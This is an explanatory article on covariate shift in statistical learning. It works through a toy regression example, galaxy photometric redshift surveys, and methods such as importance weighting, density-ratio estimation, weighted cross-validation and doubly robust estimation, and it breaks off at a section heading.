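# Covariate shift and the limits of learned estimators outside their training data

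## Labelled samples, new populations and where the bias comes from

Covariate shift occurs when some inputs are more or less common in the data used to build a predictive rule than in the cases to which it is later applied, while the relation between input and answer stays the same. The rule can then score well on the original data and still err consistently in one direction on the population it was meant for.

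Every case has measured inputs x, the covariates, and an answer y, the label. The labelled sample, or source, is the set of cases where y is known. The target population is the set of cases where y is needed but usually unknown. A supervised regressor is a function f, fitted to the labelled sample, that takes x and returns a numerical estimate of y.

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) collected much of the early work on the problem. Amos Storkey's opening chapter gives a simple example in which a model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from their recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban then changes how many people smoke, and how much, but the risk stays the same for anyone whose own habits stay the same. In Storkey's view, the ban does not make the model's predictions worse, provided the model is the right one. Much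 of the disagreement about covariate shift is about how often that condition holds.

### What a regressor computes

To fit a regressor, an analyst picks a family of functions (all straight lines, say, or all networks of a certain shape) and searches it for the member with the smallest average error on the labelled sample. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, set out the usual justification. The true risk of f is its expected loss over the whole distribution of cases, which nobody can observe. The empirical risk is the average loss over the n labelled cases:

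R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(x_i), y_i)

If the labelled cases come from the same distribution as the future ones, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as the sample size n grows, so the function that minimises the empirical risk nearly minimises the true risk. This justification for minimising empirical risk no longer holds when the distributions differ. Tamang and colleagues conclude that a model fitted this way "will perform poorly" on the new data, but that claim is too strong, as a little algebra shows.

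Take squared error as the loss. Among cases that share the same x, the average of (y − c)² equals the variance of y at that x plus (m(x) − c)², where m(x) is the mean of y given x. The best single guess c is therefore m(x). Summing over all values of x gives

average squared error on the source = scatter + Σ p_source(x) · (m(x) − f(x))²

where the scatter is the part of y that x does not determine. The rest is the misfit at each x, multiplied by how common that x is in the source. A regressor is thus an approximation to the mean of y given x. If the family contains m, a large enough sample lets the fit bring the misfit to zero at every x that occurs, and then it makes no difference how common each x was. If the family does not contain m, the fit has to accept misfit somewhere, and it accepts most of it where labelled cases are rare.

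For example, suppose x takes the values 0, 1 and 2, y is exactly x squared, and we fit a straight line by least squares to a labelled sample with mostly low values of x.

| x | True y | Share of labelled sample | Share of target population | Line's prediction | Truth minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 10% | −0.133 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 30% | 1.533 | −0.533 |
| 2 | 4 | 10% | 60% | 3.200 | 0.800 |

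In the labelled sample, x has mean 0.5 and variance 0.45, y has mean 0.7, and their covariance is 0.75. The slope is 0.75 / 0.45 = 1.667, and since a least-squares line passes through the point of means, the line is y = −0.133 + 1.667x. Its average prediction on the labelled sample is 0.70, which equals the true average. In the target population, x has mean 1.5, so the line predicts a mean of 2.37, while the true mean is 2.70. The average squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.47.

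The standard way to check for a bad fit is to set some labelled cases aside, fit the function to the rest, and score it on the cases set aside. This held-out test detects a function that has merely memorised its examples, but it doesn't detect the shortfall of 0.33, because the held-out cases have the same 60, 30 and 10 percent mix as the others. The test estimates error on the source, and adding more held-out cases only makes that estimate more precise.

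The held-out score does not rank candidates correctly for the target either. Suppose one predictor is exact at x = 0 and x = 1 but 1.26 too low at x = 2, and another is exact at 1 and 2 but off by 0.52 at 0. Both have an average squared error of 0.16 on the labelled mix, but on the target mix their errors are 0.96 and 0.03. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as a matter of definition, since a procedure that measures error only on in-domain data leaves performance elsewhere undetermined. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gives practical evidence from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. In all of these fields, ordinary training pipelines can return many predictors that have equally strong held-out scores but behave very differently in deployment.

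In the small example, averaging hides the error of 0.8 at x = 2, but an analyst could still find it in the labelled data by breaking the held-out errors down by x. This check requires labels at x = 2 and the same relation at x = 2 in both groups, and neither condition is safe to assume in general.

### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y). The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. Covariate shift is

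p_source(x) ≠ p_target(x), with p_source(y | x) = p_target(y | x).

Label shift, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, runs the other way:

p_source(y) ≠ p_target(y), with p_source(x | y) = p_target(x | y).

Spam filtering is the usual example. Suppose a certain word appears in 40 percent of spam and 10 percent of legitimate mail. If half of all mail is spam, a message containing the word is spam with probability 0.8. If spam rises to 80 percent of mail and the wording of each kind stays the same, that probability, p(y | x), rises to 0.94. When the new share of spam is known, the estimate is easy to correct by using the new p(y) in Bayes' rule in place of the old.

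Conditional shift is the general case in which the relation between input and label differs:

p_source(y | x) ≠ p_target(y | x).

The distribution of x may or may not change too. Terminology varies between papers, so readers need to check the formula in each one. Tamang and colleagues call this semantic or concept shift, and others use "concept shift" alone. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on prediction from tables, uses "conditional shift" for a different change, in which the distribution of x given y changes while the proportions of the labels stay fixed. The small example satisfies the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift because each y there belongs to exactly one x. The two definitions no longer coincide when several inputs share a label or one input can have several labels.

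The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where it puts any probability. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define it exactly as the set of points for which every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. They show that if the target has support where the source has none, p_source(y | x) is arbitrary in that region, because any values there are consistent with the source distribution. Average differences between the two conditional distributions, computed over the target, then become arbitrary too. Labelled data can therefore provide evidence about the equality that defines covariate shift only inside the source's support, however many labels there are.

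### Why the galaxies with labels are mostly bright

Galaxy surveys are a well-studied real case. As the universe expands, light from a distant galaxy stretches on its way to Earth. The redshift z is the fractional increase in wavelength, and a larger z generally means a more distant galaxy. To measure it, astronomers spread the light finely by wavelength with a spectrograph and identify dark or bright lines in the spectrum. Two lines are enough to determine z, because every possible pair of features has its own ratio of wavelengths (Newman and Gruen, 2022, *Photometric Redshifts for Next-Generation Surveys*). This spectroscopic redshift is the label. The covariates are the galaxy's brightnesses in a few broad colour bands, and an estimate of z from them is a photometric redshift, or photo-z. It is much less precise, with typical errors of 0.05(1 + z) or more for varied galaxies in a few broad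 bands, and sometimes the bands cannot distinguish between two quite different redshifts. For example, an elliptical galaxy at z = 0.3 and a spiral at z = 0.52 look almost identical in three of the common bands.

Faint objects take far more telescope time to observe spectroscopically than bright ones. When most of the noise comes from the glow of the sky, the signal-to-noise ratio of a spectrum grows in proportion to the galaxy's flux but only with the square root of the exposure time. A galaxy with a tenth of the flux then needs a hundred times the exposure to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. Dey, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Spectroscopy with DESI for Photometric Redshift Training and Calibration*, confirmed this scaling on the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which takes nearly 5,000 spectra at a time on a 4-metre telescope. Among 4,863 deliberately faint targets,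 the brighter ones gave a secure redshift more than 75 percent of the time after about two hours, and the faintest needed over seven hours for the same success rate. For the much brighter galaxies of the *DESI Bright Galaxy Survey* (2022), simulations predicted about 95 percent success in 180 seconds.

DESI should collect more than 60 million spectra over eight years. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory should image billions of galaxies, but its survey takes no spectra. Newman and Gruen estimated that obtaining spectra for the 4 billion of these galaxies that cosmologists most want to use would take nearly 16,000 years of clear, dark observing time with 5,000 fibres on a 10-metre telescope. Even then, 10 to 25 percent of faint objects would often lack a secure redshift. *Galaxy Distribution Incompleteness Testing Using Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) therefore describes the labelled sample as one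 that "thins out" at faint magnitudes. In *Diagnosing the Effects of Spectroscopic Training Set Imperfection on Photometric Redshift Performance*, Crafford, Malz and colleagues (2026) expect that a realistic training set will probably never represent the Rubin survey's faint galaxies.

Whether this counts as covariate shift depends on which variables x includes. Dey and colleagues point out that galaxies of the same colour can have different redshifts at different brightness. An estimator that uses only colours is therefore subject to a conditional shift between bright and faint samples. Adding brightness to the covariates turns that part of the problem into a covariate shift. They also note that bright galaxies do not span all the colours of fainter ones at the same redshift. No choice of covariates fixes this, because the labels are missing.

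### Four sources of error

The shortfall in the small example has only one cause by design. In real data, four causes can produce the same shortfall, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

A misspecified model, one whose family does not contain the true relation, is fitted to the wrong mix of x values. This is why the straight line above fails. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) proves that the least-squares slope depends on the distribution of x if and only if the true relation is nonlinear. It generalises this by defining a fitted quantity as well specified when it is the same for every acceptable distribution of x. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) stresses that when the relation is curved, even the "true" slope and intercept, the ones an infinite sample would yield, depend on the population. The labelled sample may also show little sign of the problem. *Models as Approximations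 I* (2014) observes that a poor model is more likely to look right over a narrow range of x, because approximations work better over short stretches. In the example above, the line y = x would have fitted the labels perfectly if they had covered only x = 0 and x = 1.

Sparse labels can make estimates inaccurate even when the model could express the truth. Suppose the model has a free value for each x, and 20 labelled cases are split 12, 6 and 2, in the same proportions as the example. If the labels had scatter, the estimate at x = 2 would rest on two cases and vary considerably between samples. Many fitting methods also regularise, adding a penalty that pulls estimates toward some default, and the pull is strongest where labels are fewest. If the default is the sample mean of 0.7 and the penalty is equivalent to two extra cases with that value, the estimate at x = 2 is (2 × 4 + 2 × 0.7) /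 4 = 2.35, against a truth of 4. With 2,000 labels at x = 2, the same penalty would give an estimate of 3.997. This error shrinks as labels accumulate, but not quickly. For several standard photo-z algorithms on simulated data, Newman and Gruen report that the excess over the best achievable error falls roughly as the number of training galaxies to the power −0.4, so ten times as many labels leave about 40 percent of the excess. The reason for that exponent is unknown.

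A random draw of 20 cases from the same source would contain none at x = 2 about one time in eight. If the source has no such cases, drawing more does not help, and the function's value at x = 2 comes from its form and its penalty. Newman and Gruen say that purely empirical photo-z methods "cannot be assumed to successfully extrapolate" to galaxies outside the range of their training sample. Most of the galaxies with labels are much brighter than those that need estimates.

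The remaining source of error is a relation that differs between the two groups, or one that noise in the inputs has blurred. Selection can bring about the difference without any change in nature. Write v = 1 for the event that a case receives a label. Then

p_source(y | x) ∝ P(v = 1 | x, y) · p(y | x).

If the chance of a label depends only on x, the first factor is constant in y and cancels, which leaves plain covariate shift. If it also depends on y, the relation between x and y in the labelled sample differs from the true one. Both happen with galaxies. Choosing targets by measured brightness is selection on x. But above a redshift of about 1.6, the strong spectral features of most galaxies leave DESI's wavelength range, so whether a galaxy gets a label depends in part on the label itself. The elliptical and the spiral that look alike in three bands can show the size of the bias. If they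 are equally common but half the ellipticals fail to give a secure redshift, the true mean redshift at that x is 0.41, but the mean among the labelled galaxies is 0.447, and a perfect fit would return 0.447 however many such labels it used.

Newman and Gruen call this kind of hidden mismatch "more treacherous" than a plain gap in coverage, with good reason, since the labelled and target galaxies can match in every measured covariate. Studies that correct for covariate shift have to assume it is absent. For example, *Improved Weak Lensing Photometric Redshift Calibration via StratLearn and Hierarchical Modeling* (2024) assumes that the distribution of redshift given the measured magnitudes is the same in both samples. Earlier, *A Galaxy Photometric Redshift Catalog for the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2007) likened the make-up of the training set to a Bayesian prior, which the estimator then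 applies to every galaxy.

A skewed sample does not always produce a large average error. Dey and Speagle (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Dramatically Outperform Bespoke Photometric Redshift Estimators*, trained six estimators on 35,011 simulated galaxies chosen to mimic the selection in real spectroscopic surveys and tested them on a representative set. The median error was below 0.0022 in units of 1 + z for all six, but between 7 and 12 percent of the individual estimates were badly wrong, depending on the estimator.

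There are four main views on how to deal with these sources of error. Those who see misspecification as the main problem propose reweighting the labelled sample until its mix of inputs matches the target's. Others, including Storkey, argue that a model able to express the true relation does not need weights, so the effort should go into a better model. A more sceptical view is that neither weights nor a better model can supply labels where there are none, so a prediction outside the labelled range is an assumption and should be trusted only as one. The fourth view is that the relation itself has often changed between source and target, or noise has obscured it, so correcting only the mix of inputs addresses the wrong problem.

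## The case for reweighting the labelled sample

Advocates of reweighting start from a simple observation. If y depends on x in the same way in both groups, every labelled case is a correct example of what happens in the target population at that x. The sample just has too many cases of some kinds and too few of others. An analyst can fix this by counting each labelled case more or less heavily, depending on how common its x is in the target. The right count is the density ratio, or importance weight:

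w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

To find the weights w, the analyst needs inputs from the target population but none of its labels. In many fields, including galaxy surveys, those inputs are easy to obtain.

### Why weighting removes the bias

Take any loss L(f(x), y). Its average over the target population is a sum over all pairs of x and y:

E_target[L] = Σ p_target(x) p(y | x) L(f(x), y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p_source(x) leaves the sum unchanged and gives

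E_target[L] = Σ p_source(x) p(y | x) w(x) L(f(x), y) = E_source[w L]

The right-hand side of the weighting identity is an average over the source, so the labelled sample can estimate it by (1/n) Σ w(x_i) L(f(x_i), y_i). The identity assumes that p(y | x) is the same in both groups and that p_source(x) is above zero wherever p_target(x) is. Adil and Błasiok (2026) point out in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* that even exact knowledge of both densities does not help if the two supports do not overlap at all.

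Hidetoshi Shimodaira brought the identity into the study of prediction in *Improving Predictive Inference under Covariate Shift by Weighting the Log-Likelihood Function* (2000). He proposed fitting a model by maximising a likelihood in which each case counts w(x) times. With squared error, this becomes weighted least squares. He showed that as the labelled sample grows, the weighted fit converges to the model in the family with the smallest target error, even if the family does not contain the true model.

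The idea comes from survey sampling. Survey designers often deliberately sample some people at higher rates than others, and Horvitz and Thompson published a general method for such samples in 1952. The analyst divides each sampled value by π, that unit's chance of selection, and adds up the results, so someone with a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 people. In the notation of a textbook chapter, *Unequal probability sampling*, the estimated total is Σ y_k / π_k.

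The small example from the previous section fits this scheme. Suppose the target population has 10,000 cases, and a case gets a label with probability 36 percent at x = 0, 6 percent at x = 1 and 1 percent at x = 2. That yields 360, 180 and 60 labels, which is the same 60, 30 and 10 percent mix as before. The values of y are 0, 1 and 4, so the estimated total is 180/0.06 + 240/0.01 = 27,000, and the mean is 2.70, as it should be. The importance weight is the same thing on a different scale. If v = 1 again means that a case receives a label, then

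w(x) = P(v = 1) / P(v = 1 | x)

Overall, 6 percent of cases get a label, but only 1 percent of cases at x = 2 do, so w at x = 2 is 0.06/0.01 = 6. Survey designers know the selection probabilities because they chose them, but under covariate shift nobody did, so the analyst has to estimate w from data.

### The example with weights

The exact weights in the example are 1/6, 1 and 6. With them, the labelled sample has a weighted mean of x of 1.5, a weighted variance of 0.45, a weighted mean of y of 2.7 and a covariance of 1.05. The slope is 1.05 / 0.45 = 2.333, and the weighted line is y = −0.8 + 2.333x.

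| x | Weight | True y | Unweighted line | Weighted line | Truth minus weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 0 | −0.133 | −0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.533 | 1.533 | −0.533 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3.200 | 3.867 | 0.133 |

The weighted line gives 2.70 at the target's mean x of 1.5, which removes the shortfall of 0.33. The average squared error on the target falls from 0.47 to 0.16. On the labelled sample it rises from 0.16 to 0.47, so an analyst who looked only at an ordinary held-out score would reject the line that predicts better on the target.

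The weighted line is still wrong at every x. Because it is still straight, weighting can only shift the larger errors to where the target has few cases, which here is x = 0. The weighted line gives the right average over the target population, but its prediction for an individual target case with x = 0 is worse than the unweighted line's.

Weighting also has a price in precision. When a few cases count heavily, the average depends on those few. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

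n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

which is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an average of the same precision, if the quantity being averaged has the same spread at every x. The weights average 1 over the source, so in a large sample n_eff is close to n / E_source[w²]. Here E_source[w²] = 0.6/36 + 0.3 + 0.1 × 36 = 3.917, and its inverse is 25.5 percent. A thousand labels therefore act like about 255.

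With only 20 labels, split 12, 6 and 2, the effective sample size is 5.1, and the two cases at x = 2 carry 60 percent of the weight. The effective sample size can also mislead. A sample of 20 with 13 cases at x = 0, 7 at x = 1 and none at x = 2 would have a higher effective sample size, 11.4, despite having no cases in the region that matters most. The problem shows up in the average weight, which is 0.46 when it should be near 1.

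### How to estimate the density ratio

Most of the literature advises against estimating p_target and p_source separately and dividing the first by the second. Where labelled cases are rare, p_source is small, so a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the ratio. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* adds that density estimation is itself a hard problem. The common methods therefore estimate the ratio without estimating either density.

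One popular method turns the task into classification. The analyst pools the inputs of the labelled sample with inputs from the target, marks each case by its origin, ignores y, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Logistic regression is a common choice. Let c(x) be the classifier's probability that a case with input x comes from the target. By Bayes' rule, the odds c(x) / (1 − c(x)) equal the density ratio times n_target / n_source, so

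w(x) = (n_source / n_target) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

For example, suppose there are 1,000 labelled cases and 5,000 target cases. At x = 2 there are 100 labelled cases and 3,000 target cases, so c = 0.968. The odds are 30, and multiplying them by 1,000/5,000 gives a weight of 6. When c is close to 1, a small change in it changes the weight a lot. Raising the classifier's probability by one percentage point, to 0.978, would raise the weight to 8.9. Accurate weights therefore require accurate probabilities, which a classifier may not give even if it usually identifies a case's origin correctly.

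Moment matching dispenses with the classifier and looks for weights that make the labelled sample resemble the target on average. In the example, suppose the weights must average 1 and must bring the mean of x to 1.5. The true weights do this, but so do 0.42, 0 and 7.5, which would put the mean of y at 3.0. If the weights also have to match the mean of x², only 1/6, 1 and 6 will do. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, warn that in general no finite list of matched moments is sure to give the true ratio. Kernel mean matching gets round this with a kernel, a function K that measures how similar two inputs are. It chooses weights that minimise the distance between two functions,

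(1/n_source) Σ w_i K(x_i, ·) and (1/n_target) Σ K(x'_j, ·)

where x_i are labelled inputs and x'_j target inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, a match between these functions amounts to matching all moments at once.

Other methods fit a function r(x) to the ratio directly. The Kullback-Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP) uses r(x) p_source(x) as a model of the target density and fits r by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, from the target density to this model. Only one term of the divergence depends on r, so KLIEP maximises the average of log r(x) over the target inputs while keeping the average of r(x) over the labelled inputs at 1.

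Least-squares fitting minimises the average of (r(x) − w(x))² over the source. That looks impossible with w unknown, but when the square is multiplied out, the cross term contains w(x) p_source(x), which is just p_target(x). Up to a constant, half the squared error equals

½ E_source[r²] − E_target[r]

and both averages need only inputs. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, use a version with a penalty for complexity, because solving one set of linear equations gives its answer.

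All of these methods work less well when the two groups are far apart. Kimura and Hino describe a partial remedy called telescoping estimation, which builds a series of intermediate datasets between source and target, estimates the ratio between each adjacent pair, and multiplies the results. Each of these ratios is easier to estimate than the ratio between source and target directly, but the intermediate datasets add no new labels.

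### Weighted cross-validation

The same weights can correct the held-out test. Multiplying each held-out squared error by w(x) before averaging recovers the target errors of 0.96 and 0.03 for the two predictors that tied on the labelled mix, using only labelled cases.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, built this into a general procedure. Ordinary cross-validation splits the labelled sample into k parts, fits the model k times with a different part left out each time, and averages the errors on the parts left out. In the weighted version, the score for part j is

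(1/n_j) Σ w(x) L(f_j(x), y)

where the sum runs over the n_j cases in part j and f_j is the function fitted without them. If each part is a single case and the weights are exact, the expected score equals the expected target error of a model fitted to n − 1 labels. The proof applies the weighting identity to the case left out. It makes no assumption about the loss, the model or the fitting method.

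They tested the procedure by fitting a straight line to a curved function, sinc(x). The 150 training inputs came from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the test inputs from one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. They used cross-validation to choose how strongly to weight the labelled cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully) in steps of 0.1. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version. Choosing by the true test error, which nobody could do in practice, gave 0.069. Noise in the labels accounts for about 0.0625 of each figure, so weighted cross-validation removed nearly all of the avoidable error. The trends were very similar, with slightly larger errors, when they estimated both densities from data, using only 100 unlabelled inputs for the test density.

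This setting is favourable because there is only one covariate and the labelled sample, though it thins out toward the target, still reaches it. Sugiyama and colleagues call it "weak" extrapolation. In harder cases the weighted score can be far too optimistic. Kimura and Hino cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in 2016 in which weighted estimates consistently understated the true error. One possible reason is that when an estimate's average depends on a few rare cases, the estimate can be right on average but too low in many samples. In the small example, a sample of 20 with no case at x = 2 gives a weighted error estimate of about 0.10 for the original line, but the true error is 0.47.

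### When a few cases carry most of the weight

The main objection to reweighting is that the weights can be unstable. Removing a bias is of little use if the result then depends on which three or four heavily weighted cases happened to enter the sample.

How serious this is depends mostly on E_source[w²], the same second moment that determines the effective sample size. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the variance of w·L is at most E_source[w²], so the weighted error estimate has a standard error of at most √(E_source[w²] / n). In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) used this second moment to prove guarantees for learning with weights, which hold even for unbounded weights if the second moment is finite.

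The condition holds for some simple pairs of distributions. If the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density −log(x), the weight grows without limit as x approaches 0, but its second moment is only 2, so the effective sample size is half the actual size. The condition fails if source and target are normal with the same mean and the target has twice the variance. The second moment is then infinite, even though both distributions cover the whole line. The second moment also depends heavily on the number of covariates. Shifting a normal distribution by one standard deviation gives a second moment of e, about 2.7. If ten independent covariates all shift that far, it is e to the power 10, about 22,000, and a thousand labels have an effective sample size below one. By the same formula, the 150 labels in the sinc experiment have an effective sample size of about ten.

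Much of the theory assumes weights that are bounded, or unbounded but exactly known. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, treat weights that are both unbounded and unknown. They start with a relative density ratio, an idea that Yamada and colleagues proposed in 2013, which compares the target with a mixture of source and target:

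φ(x) = w(x) / (α w(x) + 1 − α)

This ratio cannot exceed 1/α. With α = ½, the weights 1/6, 1 and 6 become 0.29, 1 and 1.71. Liu and colleagues estimate φ, cut off any values above a threshold, and convert back with w = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ). They assume that φ is smooth and that w has a finite moment of some order above 2, which is slightly more than Cortes and colleagues require. They prove that the estimate of φ converges as fast as any method could under these conditions. The weighted regression also comes close to the best possible rate if the number of unlabelled inputs grows fast enough relative to the number of labels. More unlabelled data widens the range of cases the result covers. These results concern rates in growing samples, so an analyst with 500 labels can't use them to decide whether to trust the weights.

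### Errors in the weights themselves

Even when the true weights are moderate, errors in the estimated weights carry over into the fit. Kato and colleagues note that estimates of the ratio usually converge more slowly than one over the square root of the sample size. The resulting bias can then dominate the ordinary sampling error.

Their remedy is doubly robust correction, which combines the weights with a separate regression f̂ that predicts y from x. For the average of y in the target population it takes a simple form:

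estimate = average of f̂(x) over target inputs + average of w(x)(y − f̂(x)) over labelled cases

This estimate starts with the model's average prediction on the target and corrects it with the weighted residuals. If f̂ is exact, the residuals average zero at every x and the weights do not matter. If the weights are exact, the correction removes whatever bias f̂ has. In the example, if f̂ is the original unweighted line, its average prediction on the target is 2.37, and the weighted residuals add 0.33 to give 2.70.

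Now suppose the weight at x = 2 is estimated as 9 when it should be 6. The weighted average of y alone would be 3.9, or 3.0 after dividing by the average weight. The doubly robust estimate is 2.94. Its error of 0.24 is the product of the share of labelled cases at x = 2, the error in the weight and the error in f̂ there (0.1 × 3 × 0.8). Because the two errors multiply, the estimate can be very accurate when the model and the weights are both fairly good, but it can still be far off when both are poor.

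To fit a parametric model g, such as a straight line, Kato and colleagues apply the same correction to the squared error. They choose the g that minimises

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) [(y_i − g(x_i))² − (f̂(x_i) − g(x_i))²] + (1/m) Σ (f̂(x'_j) − g(x'_j))²

where the first sum runs over the n labelled cases and the second over the m target inputs. They split the data in two, estimate w and f̂ on one half, evaluate the formula on the other, then swap the halves and add the results. This cross-fitting prevents f̂ and w from being tested on the cases that shaped them. They prove that the fit is consistent if either w or f̂ is, and that under further conditions its error shrinks at the usual square-root rate. They assume a bounded density ratio, so the method deals with errors in the weights but does not remove the difficulty of very large ones.

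Adil and Błasiok ask how many cases are enough to estimate the target average of an unknown function, with values between −1 and 1, to within an error ε. Some of their results support weighting. Weighting by the ratio of two separate density estimates works if both estimates are accurate enough and few target cases have a ratio above some limit B. The algorithm ignores labelled cases whose estimated ratio exceeds a threshold, and needs a number of labels proportional to B²/ε². For two normal distributions in d dimensions that are close together, a number of cases proportional to d²/ε² is enough.

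Adil and Błasiok give what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of the source-target classifier with logistic regression. It covers distributions from the same exponential family, such as the normal or Poisson family. The guarantee is much weaker, because the number of cases grows as B⁴D/ε⁸, where B now limits the distance between the distributions and D is the number of parameters. Halving the error multiplies that number by 256. With B = 4, D = 2 and ε = 0.1, it is about 51 billion, before any constant. This is an upper limit, and practitioners get by with far fewer cases, but the proof does little to explain why.

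Adil and Błasiok also observe that, under its standard analysis, kernel mean matching needs at least as many labels, up to constant factors, as the naive method of fitting a model to the labelled sample and averaging its predictions over the target inputs. They accept that kernel mean matching often does better in practice, but argue that existing theory has not shown why.

### Using weaker weights

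The most common remedy for unstable weights is to weaken them. Shimodaira proposed raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 ignores the weights, λ = 1 applies them in full, and values in between pull extreme weights toward 1. This accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance.

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) derives the limiting distribution of the fitted coefficients for any fixed λ when the weights are known. Part of that distribution's variance comes from the scatter of y around its mean at each x. In the example, if the scatter has variance σ² and the number of labels n is large, this part is as follows.

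| λ | Weights at x = 0, 1, 2 | Fitted line | Predicted target mean | Misfit on target | Added error from scatter | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | −0.133 + 1.667x | 2.37 | 0.47 | 4.2σ²/n | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.41, 1, 2.45 | −0.380 + 2x | 2.62 | 0.22 | 4.9σ²/n | 62% |
| 1 | 0.17, 1, 6 | −0.8 + 2.333x | 2.70 | 0.16 | 6.2σ²/n | 25.5% |

Half-strength weights remove about three quarters of the shortfall in the mean and keep 62 percent of the effective sample size. Full weighting cuts the effective sample size by a factor of four, which overstates the loss of precision here. The error from scatter rises by less than half, because the unweighted estimate at x = 2 also relies on cases that mostly lie elsewhere.

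The best λ depends on the noise and the number of labels. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, the unweighted line has the lowest total error of the three fits below roughly 45 labels, half-strength weights do best from there to about 350, and full weights do best beyond that. An analyst does not know the misfit in advance, so they have to choose λ from the data. Shimodaira used an information criterion, which balances fit against complexity, and Sugiyama and colleagues used weighted cross-validation.

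Zhang and colleagues object that both methods settle on a single λ, which ignores the uncertainty about which value is right. They fit the model at a range of values and average the fitted models, using the data to set each model's share. They prove that, if the model is misspecified, the target error of the average approaches that of the best possible mix of the candidates, which an analyst could find only by knowing the truth. In their simulations and one application to real data, averaging often predicted better than rules that pick one λ.

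They also prove that when the model is correctly specified and the penalty grows with the sample size, nearly all of the share goes to fits near λ = 0, the unweighted end. With such a model, every λ leads to the same true coefficients in the limit, so strong weights add variance without correcting anything.

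## The case for a better model instead of weights

If a correct model does not need weights, the analyst can work on improving the model instead. Storkey and others who take this view hold that, within the range of the labelled data, a skewed mix of inputs biases only a misspecified model. The remedy is then a model flexible enough to express the true relation, with broader labelled data to make its estimates precise.

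### The example with a quadratic

Suppose the analyst in the small example fits y = a + bx + cx² instead of a straight line. The labels are 0, 1 and 4 at x = 0, 1 and 2, so the fit gives the true values, a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The model then has no error at any x, and its predicted target mean is 2.70 without any weights.

Adding the weights 1/6, 1 and 6 would not change the fitted curve. The curve has three coefficients for three input values, so it can pass through the average label at every x. All labels at the same x have the same weight, so weighting does not change those averages, even if the labels at an x differ.

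Now suppose the true relationship is a straight line. A line fitted to any mix of inputs is then unbiased, and weighting only makes it less precise. If σ² is again the variance of the scatter and the number of labels, n, is large, the errors on the target are as follows.

| Fit | Misfit if y = x² | Misfit if the truth is a line | Added error from scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted line | 0.47 | 0 | 4.2σ²/n |
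| Weighted line | 0.16 | 0 | 6.2σ²/n |
| Quadratic, weighted or not | 0 | 0 | 7.2σ²/n |

If the true relationship is linear, the weighted line needs 46 percent more labels than the unweighted one for the same precision. The quadratic needs 70 percent more, because it also estimates a curvature that is zero.

### When no method can beat the unweighted fit

Shimodaira had already shown that, with a correct model and a large sample, the unweighted fit is the best of all the weighted ones. That left open whether some cleverer method could do better. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that none can, up to a constant factor. Their result concerns ordinary maximum likelihood, which for normally distributed scatter is the same as least squares. Once the sample is large enough, its excess error on the target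 is roughly proportional to

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the source and target. They measure how precisely a typical case from each determines the model's parameters. The inverse of I_S gives the uncertainty in the fitted parameters, and I_T determines how much that uncertainty matters on the target. For the unweighted line in the table, the trace is 4.2.

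The result doesn't require a bounded density ratio, which matters a lot in practice. In one example, a linear regression has no intercept and d independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in the source. If the inputs have mean vector α and variance s² each in the target, the trace is ‖α‖² + s²d. When ten inputs all shift by one standard deviation, the trace rises from 10 to 20, so the analyst needs about twice as many labels. The same shift gave the weights a second moment of about 22,000. Doubling the variance of one of the ten inputs instead would make the weights' second moment infinite, but it would raise the trace only from 10 to 11, so the analyst would need about 10 percent more labels.

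All of this depends on the linear model being right. For misspecified models with a bounded density ratio, Ge and colleagues prove that weighting is the best possible method, though only for some specially constructed distributions and models.

They argue that the well-specified case matters more and more in practice because modern models have enough parameters to express nearly any relation. This is the weakest step in the argument, because their theorems assume that the loss has a single minimum and that the labels determine every parameter. A network with more parameters than labels normally satisfies neither condition, so the theorems do not cover most of the models that come closest to being well specified.

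### Checking whether a model is good enough

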